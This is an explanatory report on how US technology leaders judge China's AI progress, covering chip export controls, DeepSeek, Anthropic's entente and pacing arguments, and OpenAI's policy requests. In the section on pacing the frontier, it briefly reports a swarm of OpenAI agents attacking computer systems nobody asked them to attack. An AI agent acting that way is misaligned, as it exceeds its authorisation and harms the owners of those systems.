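# How US AI and technology leaders assess China's ability to compete in AI

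## What "behind in AI" means, and how Eric Schmidt's estimates changed

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. How far China trails, and whether it can catch up, matters for American policy on chip exports, research funding and regulation. Officials and journalists often ask the heads of American technology companies, whose answers range from a US lead of several years to almost no lead.

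Four US technology leaders have spoken often about China's ability to compete in AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, no longer runs an AI company. But *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) noted his investments in AI start-ups and his huge stake in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to the models behind it. Jensen Huang led Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, until 12 November 2026, when the company announced his resignation.

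### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes computing power (compute), talent, data, energy and capital. Most compute comes from specialised chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which the developers' software adjusts as the model works through trillions of fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text takes four times the compute. Talented engineers can get the same result with fewer operations. Data comes from the web, from private collections and increasingly from other models. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and investors have to pay for all this well before the revenue arrives.

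These inputs can substitute for one another only up to a point. A company short of chips can partly compensate with better methods or with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But it still needs many chips, both for training and afterward, because every answer a model gives a user also uses compute.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access. When people say China is some number of months behind, they usually mean the model gap, which is the time between a US model reaching a level of performance, typically on a standard test called a benchmark, and a Chinese model matching it.

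### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad set in October 2022, which cut China off from high-end processors such as Nvidia's A100, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, reduced versions that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the bureau widened the rules to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

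Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April, and in May it said it would not enforce the Biden rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It let H20 sales resume in July, after intense lobbying by Huang, and in August it announced a 15 percent fee on them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 if the government received 25 percent, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. By the bureau's measure of processing power, the H200 is six to seven times as powerful as the H20.

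The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but they would now review applications case by case for chips under two limits. One is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and H20 fall under both limits, while the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds both. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order, ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as to US users, and have an independent US laboratory test the chips. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government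 collect its 25 percent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

In July, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing did not admit the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August, and then under import licences that it granted case by case. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, whom Technopolis News cites, thinks China's government would rather build demand for its own chip industry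 than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

On 17 November 2026 Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports new doubts about the whole licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the latest quarter and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

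Two days later, a rule took effect that also restricts renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions like this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison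 Foerster also lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

At the end of 2026, American companies can still apply to sell H20 or H200 chips to China, but Nvidia is shipping neither.

### DeepSeek's releases

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, did more than any other Chinese laboratory to unsettle American opinion. It released an open-weight model called V3 on 26 December 2024. According to the model's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips from the period between the first export controls and their tightening a year later. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This sum excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, though many commentators took it for the whole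 cost of the model.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, whose preview version had come out four months earlier. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. Amodei saw the releases as a reason for stricter chip controls. Schmidt had already changed his mind about China two months earlier because of other models.

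### Schmidt's estimates, 2017 to 2026

Schmidt gave his first well-known estimate in November 2017, at a conference in Washington, while he chaired both Alphabet and a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. He assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly". The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* goes further than that estimate. Its date comes from his summary of China's national AI plan, published that July, which aimed for China to be level by 2020, better by 2025 and dominant by 2030. He took the plan seriously, partly because he had been in China that spring when the country's top computer scientists all turned up to watch a Google program play its best go player. He called for more federal money for basic research, which the administration proposed to cut,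 and for an immigration policy that would let foreign researchers in.

In 2020 he made the same case without giving a number. At an online event that Vanian covered, he warned that Americans might ask in 10 or 20 years how they had missed China's rise, and said that private philanthropy could not replace government research money. Vanian thought that Schmidt and the politicians alongside him appeared to be stoking fear of China to create urgency about funding. That caution applies to all of Schmidt's estimates, because he has usually offered them in support of a request, and for most of this period he advised the government on the same subject while holding shares that stood to gain from its support. In February 2021, when he chaired a national commission on AI that Congress had created, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the American lead was "one or two years".

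Schmidt's estimate had grown by May 2024, when he said at an AI exposition in Washington that the United States was two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity". He thought China's biggest obstacle was its shortage of chips. "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up," he said. AIM's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* also reports his view that premature regulation could spoil the lead, citing Europe as a warning.

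Six months later, Schmidt had dropped that view. In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, published in November 2024, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". He said that in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released language models that rivalled the best American ones, which he had never thought possible. The machine transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* names them as Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and "Hongyong", almost certainly Tencent's Hunyuan. Tencent had just published an open-weight version of Hunyuan and compared it with the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, then the leading American open-weight family. Schmidt concluded that China had caught up or was very close behind.

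Schmidt was right to revise his estimate, but "caught up" was too strong. Llama 3 was the best model that an American company gave away, and OpenAI had already shown o1, which was well ahead of it in mathematics. A Chinese model level with Llama 3 was therefore some months behind the American frontier, which would still have been a large change from two and a half years.

He went further at Harvard that same month, saying that the United States was falling behind. The Harvard Crimson noted that he had said at the same forum a year earlier that it led. He now said that China had engineers, chips and data to match America's, more electric power for training, and a government that deliberately over-invests in key industries. He had expected the lead to last, he said, because he and other experts had always assumed that software would leak but "figured you could constrain hardware", and for a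 while that had worked. According to the Crimson, he said that Chinese firms had since matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own. But the article quotes him as saying only that the Chinese "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". That narrower claim is easier to defend, because a company can assemble enough chips by buying them before a ban, as DeepSeek did with its H800s.

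Schmidt's change of mind in late 2024 appears to have been a return to something like his earlier view. In 2017 he expected China to begin closing the gap quickly from about 2022, and in 2021 he thought the US lead was already short. His May 2024 estimate of a longer lead was the exception, and it rested on a belief that the chip controls were holding China back. When good Chinese models appeared anyway, he no longer had that reason for thinking the lead was long.

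In 2025 Schmidt turned to competition in applying AI. In a New York Times essay that August, he and the researcher Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley had become too absorbed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas, while China was putting existing AI to use. At the All-In Summit the following month, he said that Chinese firms lacked the chips and the deep capital markets to pursue AGI on the American scale. He worried more about consumer apps and robots. He thought Shanghai's companies were trying to do with robots what Chinese carmakers had already done with electric vehicles.

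Schmidt still measures the gap in months, though. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), reported a talk in which he put it at under six months, a matter of "nanoseconds" in his world. He said he had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to succeed but was now failing. Chinese engineers, he said, had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and had used software to get around the delays and design limits. He liked having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-weight models, because it put the technology beyond anyone's control, including America's. The talk may be a year older than the site's date of May 2026, because the site places it at the second edition of an exposition first held in 2024. Either way, the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA reported a similar estimate in the summer of 2026,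 in *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, where he put the gap at half a year and warned of a severe shortage of electricity for AI.

His latest statement combines the two ways of measuring. On 22 October 2026, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, he said that the gap had shrunk to about six months, whereas a year or two earlier it had been one or two years. He added that China's models had the advantage in cost and that China was faster at putting them to use, and he predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. The state newspaper China Daily reported these remarks in *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), which also reports him as saying that the contest is not zero-sum and that China is not America's enemy. A Chinese state outlet has good reason to select those remarks, but the forecast about other countries matches what he was saying in 2025.

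Schmidt's recollection in this last account of the trend does not fit what he said at the time. Two years before October 2026 is the autumn of 2024, and by that November he was saying that China had caught up or nearly so. His figures are best read as the impressions of a well-connected observer. They show the direction in which his opinion moved, but a difference of six months between two of them probably means little.

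Schmidt has also been inconsistent about how much a short gap matters. At Harvard he argued that the first country to reach AGI would gain a profound advantage, because it could set AI scientists to work on further advances, and that even a few months' lead "can get amplified". On this view, a six-month lead could be decisive. At other times he has leaned towards the view that progress does not feed on itself in this way, in which case a six-month lead would matter less, and a model's price and number of users may matter more.

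### Four things a country can be behind in

Much of the disagreement about China comes from people using "behind" for several different comparisons. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other dimensions of progress, under pressure from constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. At least four comparisons need to be distinguished.

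People usually judge which country is behind by comparing each country's best model, and the natural way to measure the gap is in time. The answer still depends on whether one compares open-weight models with each other or the best Chinese model with the best closed American one, and on whether one counts models that companies have built but not released.

A country can also be behind in chips, whether in the quality of those it designs, the number it can make, or the number its companies can get by any means, including renting abroad. A shortage may not show up in the model gap right away, because a laboratory with few chips may still train one excellent model but be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments as its rivals. So Schmidt could be right that China had assembled enough chips for a good model while American companies still had far more compute.

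Diffusion means the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy and into other countries. Schmidt's forecast that most of the world will use Chinese models is about diffusion. For it to come true, those models need only be good enough, cheap, and free to download, not the best. A six-month lead at the frontier does little to prevent this, since most users do not need frontier models.

Schmidt's worry about robots comes from China's strength in manufacturing. A country with many factories, suppliers and production engineers can put an adequate model into many machines, and a better model does not give another country the factories to do the same. China's manufacturing strength has helped it less with chips, even though they are also made in factories, because the most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Export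 controls cover that equipment as well as the chips.

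## Amodei: China's chances depend on access to chips

Schmidt took good Chinese models as a sign that the chip controls were failing, but Dario Amodei concluded from DeepSeek's models that the controls mattered more than ever. He thinks China has excellent AI engineers whose progress depends mainly on how many advanced chips they can get. The US government strongly influences that number, so he thinks American policy can still determine how well China does.

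### The entente strategy

Amodei had settled on this policy before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and in poor countries, but one part deals with war and government. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it also improves the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand at the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

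Amodei called his proposal the entente strategy, after a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies, whose members he did not list, would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The lead would give the coalition military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for any country that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s had shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. At best, he thought, this could lead to an "eternal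 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

The strategy only works if the coalition uses its lead well. The magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he is handing a terrible power to an American military under dangerous leadership. The physicist Max Tegmark noted that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argued that it goes against America's security interests, regardless of its ethics.

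### The DeepSeek essay

On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in the Wall Street Journal for stronger chip controls. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most of science and engineering by 2027, like "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". Two weeks later DeepSeek released R1, and many people concluded that good AI no longer required so many chips. Amodei replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he explained how AI improves and gets cheaper.

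Amodei began with scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve steadily as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

The price of any given ability also falls. A better design or a faster chip might let a developer reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms made training about 1.68 times cheaper each year, and he guessed that the factor was now about 4. Companies don't buy fewer chips as a result, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they spend the savings, and more, on training one.

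Occasionally developers also find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on text from the internet. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers in subjects such as math and programming. Companies were still spending so little on this stage that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply, as DeepSeek had done with R1. Amodei expected this period to end soon, as spending on the second stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

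Amodei thought that V3, the base model, was DeepSeek's real achievement, but he argued that even its low cost was normal. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a company should be able to match a year-old American model for about a quarter of the original cost. V3 did not quite match those models. Amodei put it about a factor of two lower on the curve, so a model of its quality would have cost half as much in the first place. Combining the two factors, V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models.

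Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 was about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend predicted. Amodei therefore called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

Amodei's calculation is rough, because the factors of four and two are his own guesses and outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost. He also allowed for about a year of falling costs, although by his own dates DeepSeek trained V3 only 7 to 10 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. At his rate, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, so the expected saving is a factor of 4.5 to 6.3. On those numbers, V3 was about on trend, not behind it. His main point still holds, because people had been alarmed by a comparison between $6 million and billions.

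Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a considerably lower cost. V3 was still somewhat weaker than those models, so the full gap was slightly longer. He did consider it new and important that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

Amodei cited press reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They would have cost about $1 billion, and he guessed that the largest American laboratories had only two or three times as many. If so, DeepSeek's success was no evidence that a laboratory could do without chips. He also did not think it showed that the export controls had failed, because they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argued that a buyer can hide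 $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

### Two possible worlds

Amodei thought the real test would come with AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He expected such AI to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have that many chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, with such AI on both sides. He did not expect that balance to last, because China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn their lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could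 keep China from getting millions of chips.

One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* was that China could steal the first such models almost as soon as they existed. A possible answer in the same discussion is that China would probably still lack the compute to run stolen models on a competitive scale.

Amodei also had a safety reason for wanting a lead, which he explained to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk soon after the essay. He argued that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down to be careful. If America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. It could gain that lead by going faster, but this would leave less time for care, whereas holding China back would not. Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that the controls create customers for Huawei. Amodei replied that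 Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period was 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030.

Amodei therefore opposed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In December 2025, a month before the decision took effect, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips was the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. At Davos that month, he called the sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

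### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the argument at greater length in *2028* (May 2026). It estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The lead in chips looked far larger. Anthropic cited an analysis that put the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at only 4 percent of Nvidia's.

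China's models are only slightly behind American ones despite its large disadvantage in chips, which is puzzling if chips matter as much as Amodei thinks. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories get around the controls by smuggling in chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It also rejected the idea that a shortage of chips would make Chinese engineers inventive enough to catch up. It argued that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute, so the side with more chips should also find more of the improvements.

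If Washington and its allies closed off both workarounds, Anthropic thought America might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It gave reasons to expect the lead to grow, but no calculation for those figures.

In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, the American government has done this. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match a large American advance until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade. In the second scenario, the loopholes have stayed open and the government has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world from data centres they run.

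The second scenario looks a lot like 2026. Anthropic's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models trail by a few months, roughly as they did when the paper came out. The harm comes mostly from diffusion, which also worries Schmidt. Anthropic nevertheless ranks the capability of models above the other fronts on which it thinks the countries compete, which are adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. The situation in May 2026 did not fit either of the worlds that Amodei had described in 2025. By Anthropic's account, China had too little compute for the bipolar world, but its models were too good for the unipolar one. However, Amodei had been writing about more powerful AI than anyone had yet released, and he had allowed until the end of 2027 for it to arrive.

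Anthropic asked for tighter controls, more money to enforce them, action against distillation, and government help in selling American AI abroad. It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. Amodei had been less concerned about this in the ChinaTalk interview, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at any moment. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access covers much of what Anthropic requested on foreign data centres.

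### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

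According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei said that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, China could pull ahead, which he said would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He feared that Chinese projects would either run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid or succeed and let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

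Because of this condition, the size of the model gap matters for safety. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of several months would not give America that much time, so it would need a longer lead or a slowdown in China as well. He wanted both. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such steps would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

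That critical period now ends between 2029 and 2031, whereas in early 2025 he had first named 2026 and 2027, with 2030 as the latest date. The change is modest, but it matters for his reply about Huawei because a longer period gives China's chipmakers more time to catch up.

The condition also assumes that China would maintain its pace if American companies slowed down. A month earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American advances to steal. Anthropic's own account of distillation supports their argument. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the lead should be measured in months. On this view, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes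 over more research, compute would provide additional researchers and experiments, so the United States could give up a few months of its lead and still be stronger. Like Amodei's plan, this depends on the export controls remaining effective.

In November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December he was more open to the idea. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (Reuters, 2026), he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would regulate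 their own companies and constrain China through export and security measures, while China held back because AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because a verified global freeze would not let authoritarian states get ahead. Amodei had also told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that only compelling evidence of danger could bring the US and China to cooperate, and that people who wanted a pause should start by finding it. By autumn 2026 he was citing such evidence.

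### Objections and Amodei's replies

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never defines a "lead", although each country may be ahead in different things. He also thinks Amodei claims but does not show that a better model leads to military dominance, since drones also require minerals, factories and engineers.

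Amodei's earlier writing answers part of this. He took factories into account in the DeepSeek essay, where he feared parity because China has the industrial base to turn good AI into weapons. Anthropic's scenarios paper also gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. The argument is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks, where a lead of a few months may be enough to do damage. He has offered much less support for it on drones, and it is unclear how large a lead in models would outweigh a shortage of factories.

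Other critics point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains political importance and market value when its technology seems to decide the fate of nations. In the US, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of using the Chinese threat to justify regulation that would entrench its position. The accusation fits Anthropic's wider lobbying better than the scenarios paper, whose main recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports.

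Amodei has replied that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also told ChinaTalk that whether a rival's model is open-weight hardly matters commercially, because Anthropic's main competitors are whoever releases strong models. By that reasoning, strong Chinese models compete with Anthropic's, and chip controls make such models harder to build. Anthropic also went public in November 2026, so its investors have a stake in the size of its lead. These commercial interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to give less weight to the figures that only Anthropic can check.

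Beijing responded to the September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Some accounts made the official reaction sound harsher than it was. Stan writes that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony", but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry made this charge about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

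Amodei would find it hard to deny the charge of Cold War thinking. He made the comparisons to Atoms for Peace and 1991 himself, and he wrote in 2024 that the world seemed to be heading for a second Cold War. He says in his defence that he wants to keep China from military dominance, not from the medical and economic benefits of AI.

The most direct objection to Amodei's plan is that pursuing dominance makes cooperation harder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out in the Global Times that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal on pacing that keeps it permanently in second place. Bauschard adds that a growing American lead could make Beijing think its time to act is running out, and cites a warning that China might then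 move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects.

Anthropic argues the opposite, that China will be most willing to discuss safety when America is far ahead, and that an overwhelming advantage deters aggression. This may be true once America has that lead, but Bauschard worries about the years when it is still building it. It is also unclear what China would gain from an agreement, because Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during negotiations. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. Some cooperation is therefore possible under the controls, although a hotline does not require either country to slow down.

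## Altman and Huang: staying ahead by building and selling

Amodei's plan depends on keeping chips out of China. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang focus more on what America builds and sells. Altman wants more American data centres and wants friendly countries to use American AI. Huang wanted Nvidia to sell chips almost everywhere, including China.

### Altman's two futures

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and extend their power. He said in the opening, which appears in AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?*, that "there is no third option". He thought America was ahead, without saying by how much, but called its continued leadership "far from guaranteed" because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch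 up. If they succeeded, he expected them to use AI for spying and cyberweapons and to make foreign companies hand over user data, according to an extract in OODA Loop (2024).

Altman proposed four steps, summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). American companies would tighten security so that the coalition kept its lead. They would also build far more data centres and power plants. Washington would adopt "commercial diplomacy", with rules on AI exports and foreign investment. Finally, the coalition would set up international bodies to agree on norms for AI, perhaps modelled on ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

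This resembles the entente strategy that Amodei published three months later, but Altman said much less about what the coalition would do with its lead. He also left out an obvious third possibility, that both countries would have powerful AI and neither would control its future. Amodei considered this outcome and feared it.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to make AI companies a "national champion" that the government would then subsidise. It also reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data when OpenAI had taken much of that data from its creators.

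### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

OpenAI's next major statement on China makes Bade's suspicion look reasonable. On 13 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, signed by its policy chief, Chris Lehane. OpenAI wrote that R1 was at best level with several American models, but that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

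OpenAI listed four Chinese advantages. An authoritarian state can quickly direct data, energy, talent and money to AI. It can use its Belt and Road programme, which finances infrastructure abroad, to push other countries towards Chinese AI. Chinese companies would also escape the AI laws that American states were considering, and could ignore copyright when they train models. Nearly all of these matched a request by OpenAI, which wanted federal help to build data centres and power lines, protection from state laws, and a guarantee that training on copyrighted work is legal. It warned that without that guarantee the race was "effectively over". OpenAI was then defending itself against copyright suits from newspapers and authors, so this claim most needs independent support, but the company offered little.

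OpenAI's proposals on exports were more detailed than Altman's op-ed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove the limits on how much compute they could buy. China and its allies would stay in the bottom tier, under strict controls. OpenAI even suggested extending those controls to the chips needed to run models at scale and for reinforcement learning. It also wanted allied countries to ban Huawei's chips. It described the aim in commercial terms, defining the total market as the world minus China and its few allies and arguing that the government should help win as much of it as possible.

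In the same document, OpenAI said that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same modest improvement, so a country with a tenth of the compute would be only one step behind. This may partly explain why Chinese models trail by months despite a very large shortage of chips. But OpenAI added that the economic value of each step grows extremely fast. If so, even one step could matter a great deal.

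Altman was vague about the size of the US lead. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him on 8 May 2025 how close China was, he said it was hard to know but "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025). He also told the senators that the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy. In another submission that October, OpenAI called electricity a strategic asset that the American advantage depends on.

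### Altman's doubts about chip controls

In August 2025 Altman contradicted his company, which had asked for strict export controls five months earlier. Over dinner with a few reporters in San Francisco, he said he was worried about China and that the contest couldn't be reduced to who was ahead. He said China could probably build capacity for running models faster, but that research and products were separate matters. When a reporter asked whether he would be reassured if fewer advanced chips reached China, he replied, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought the government might control the wrong thing, or that China might build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. Newsio's *OpenAI’s Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China’s next-gen AI threat* (2025), which carries CNBC's account of the dinner, gives no further argument from him.

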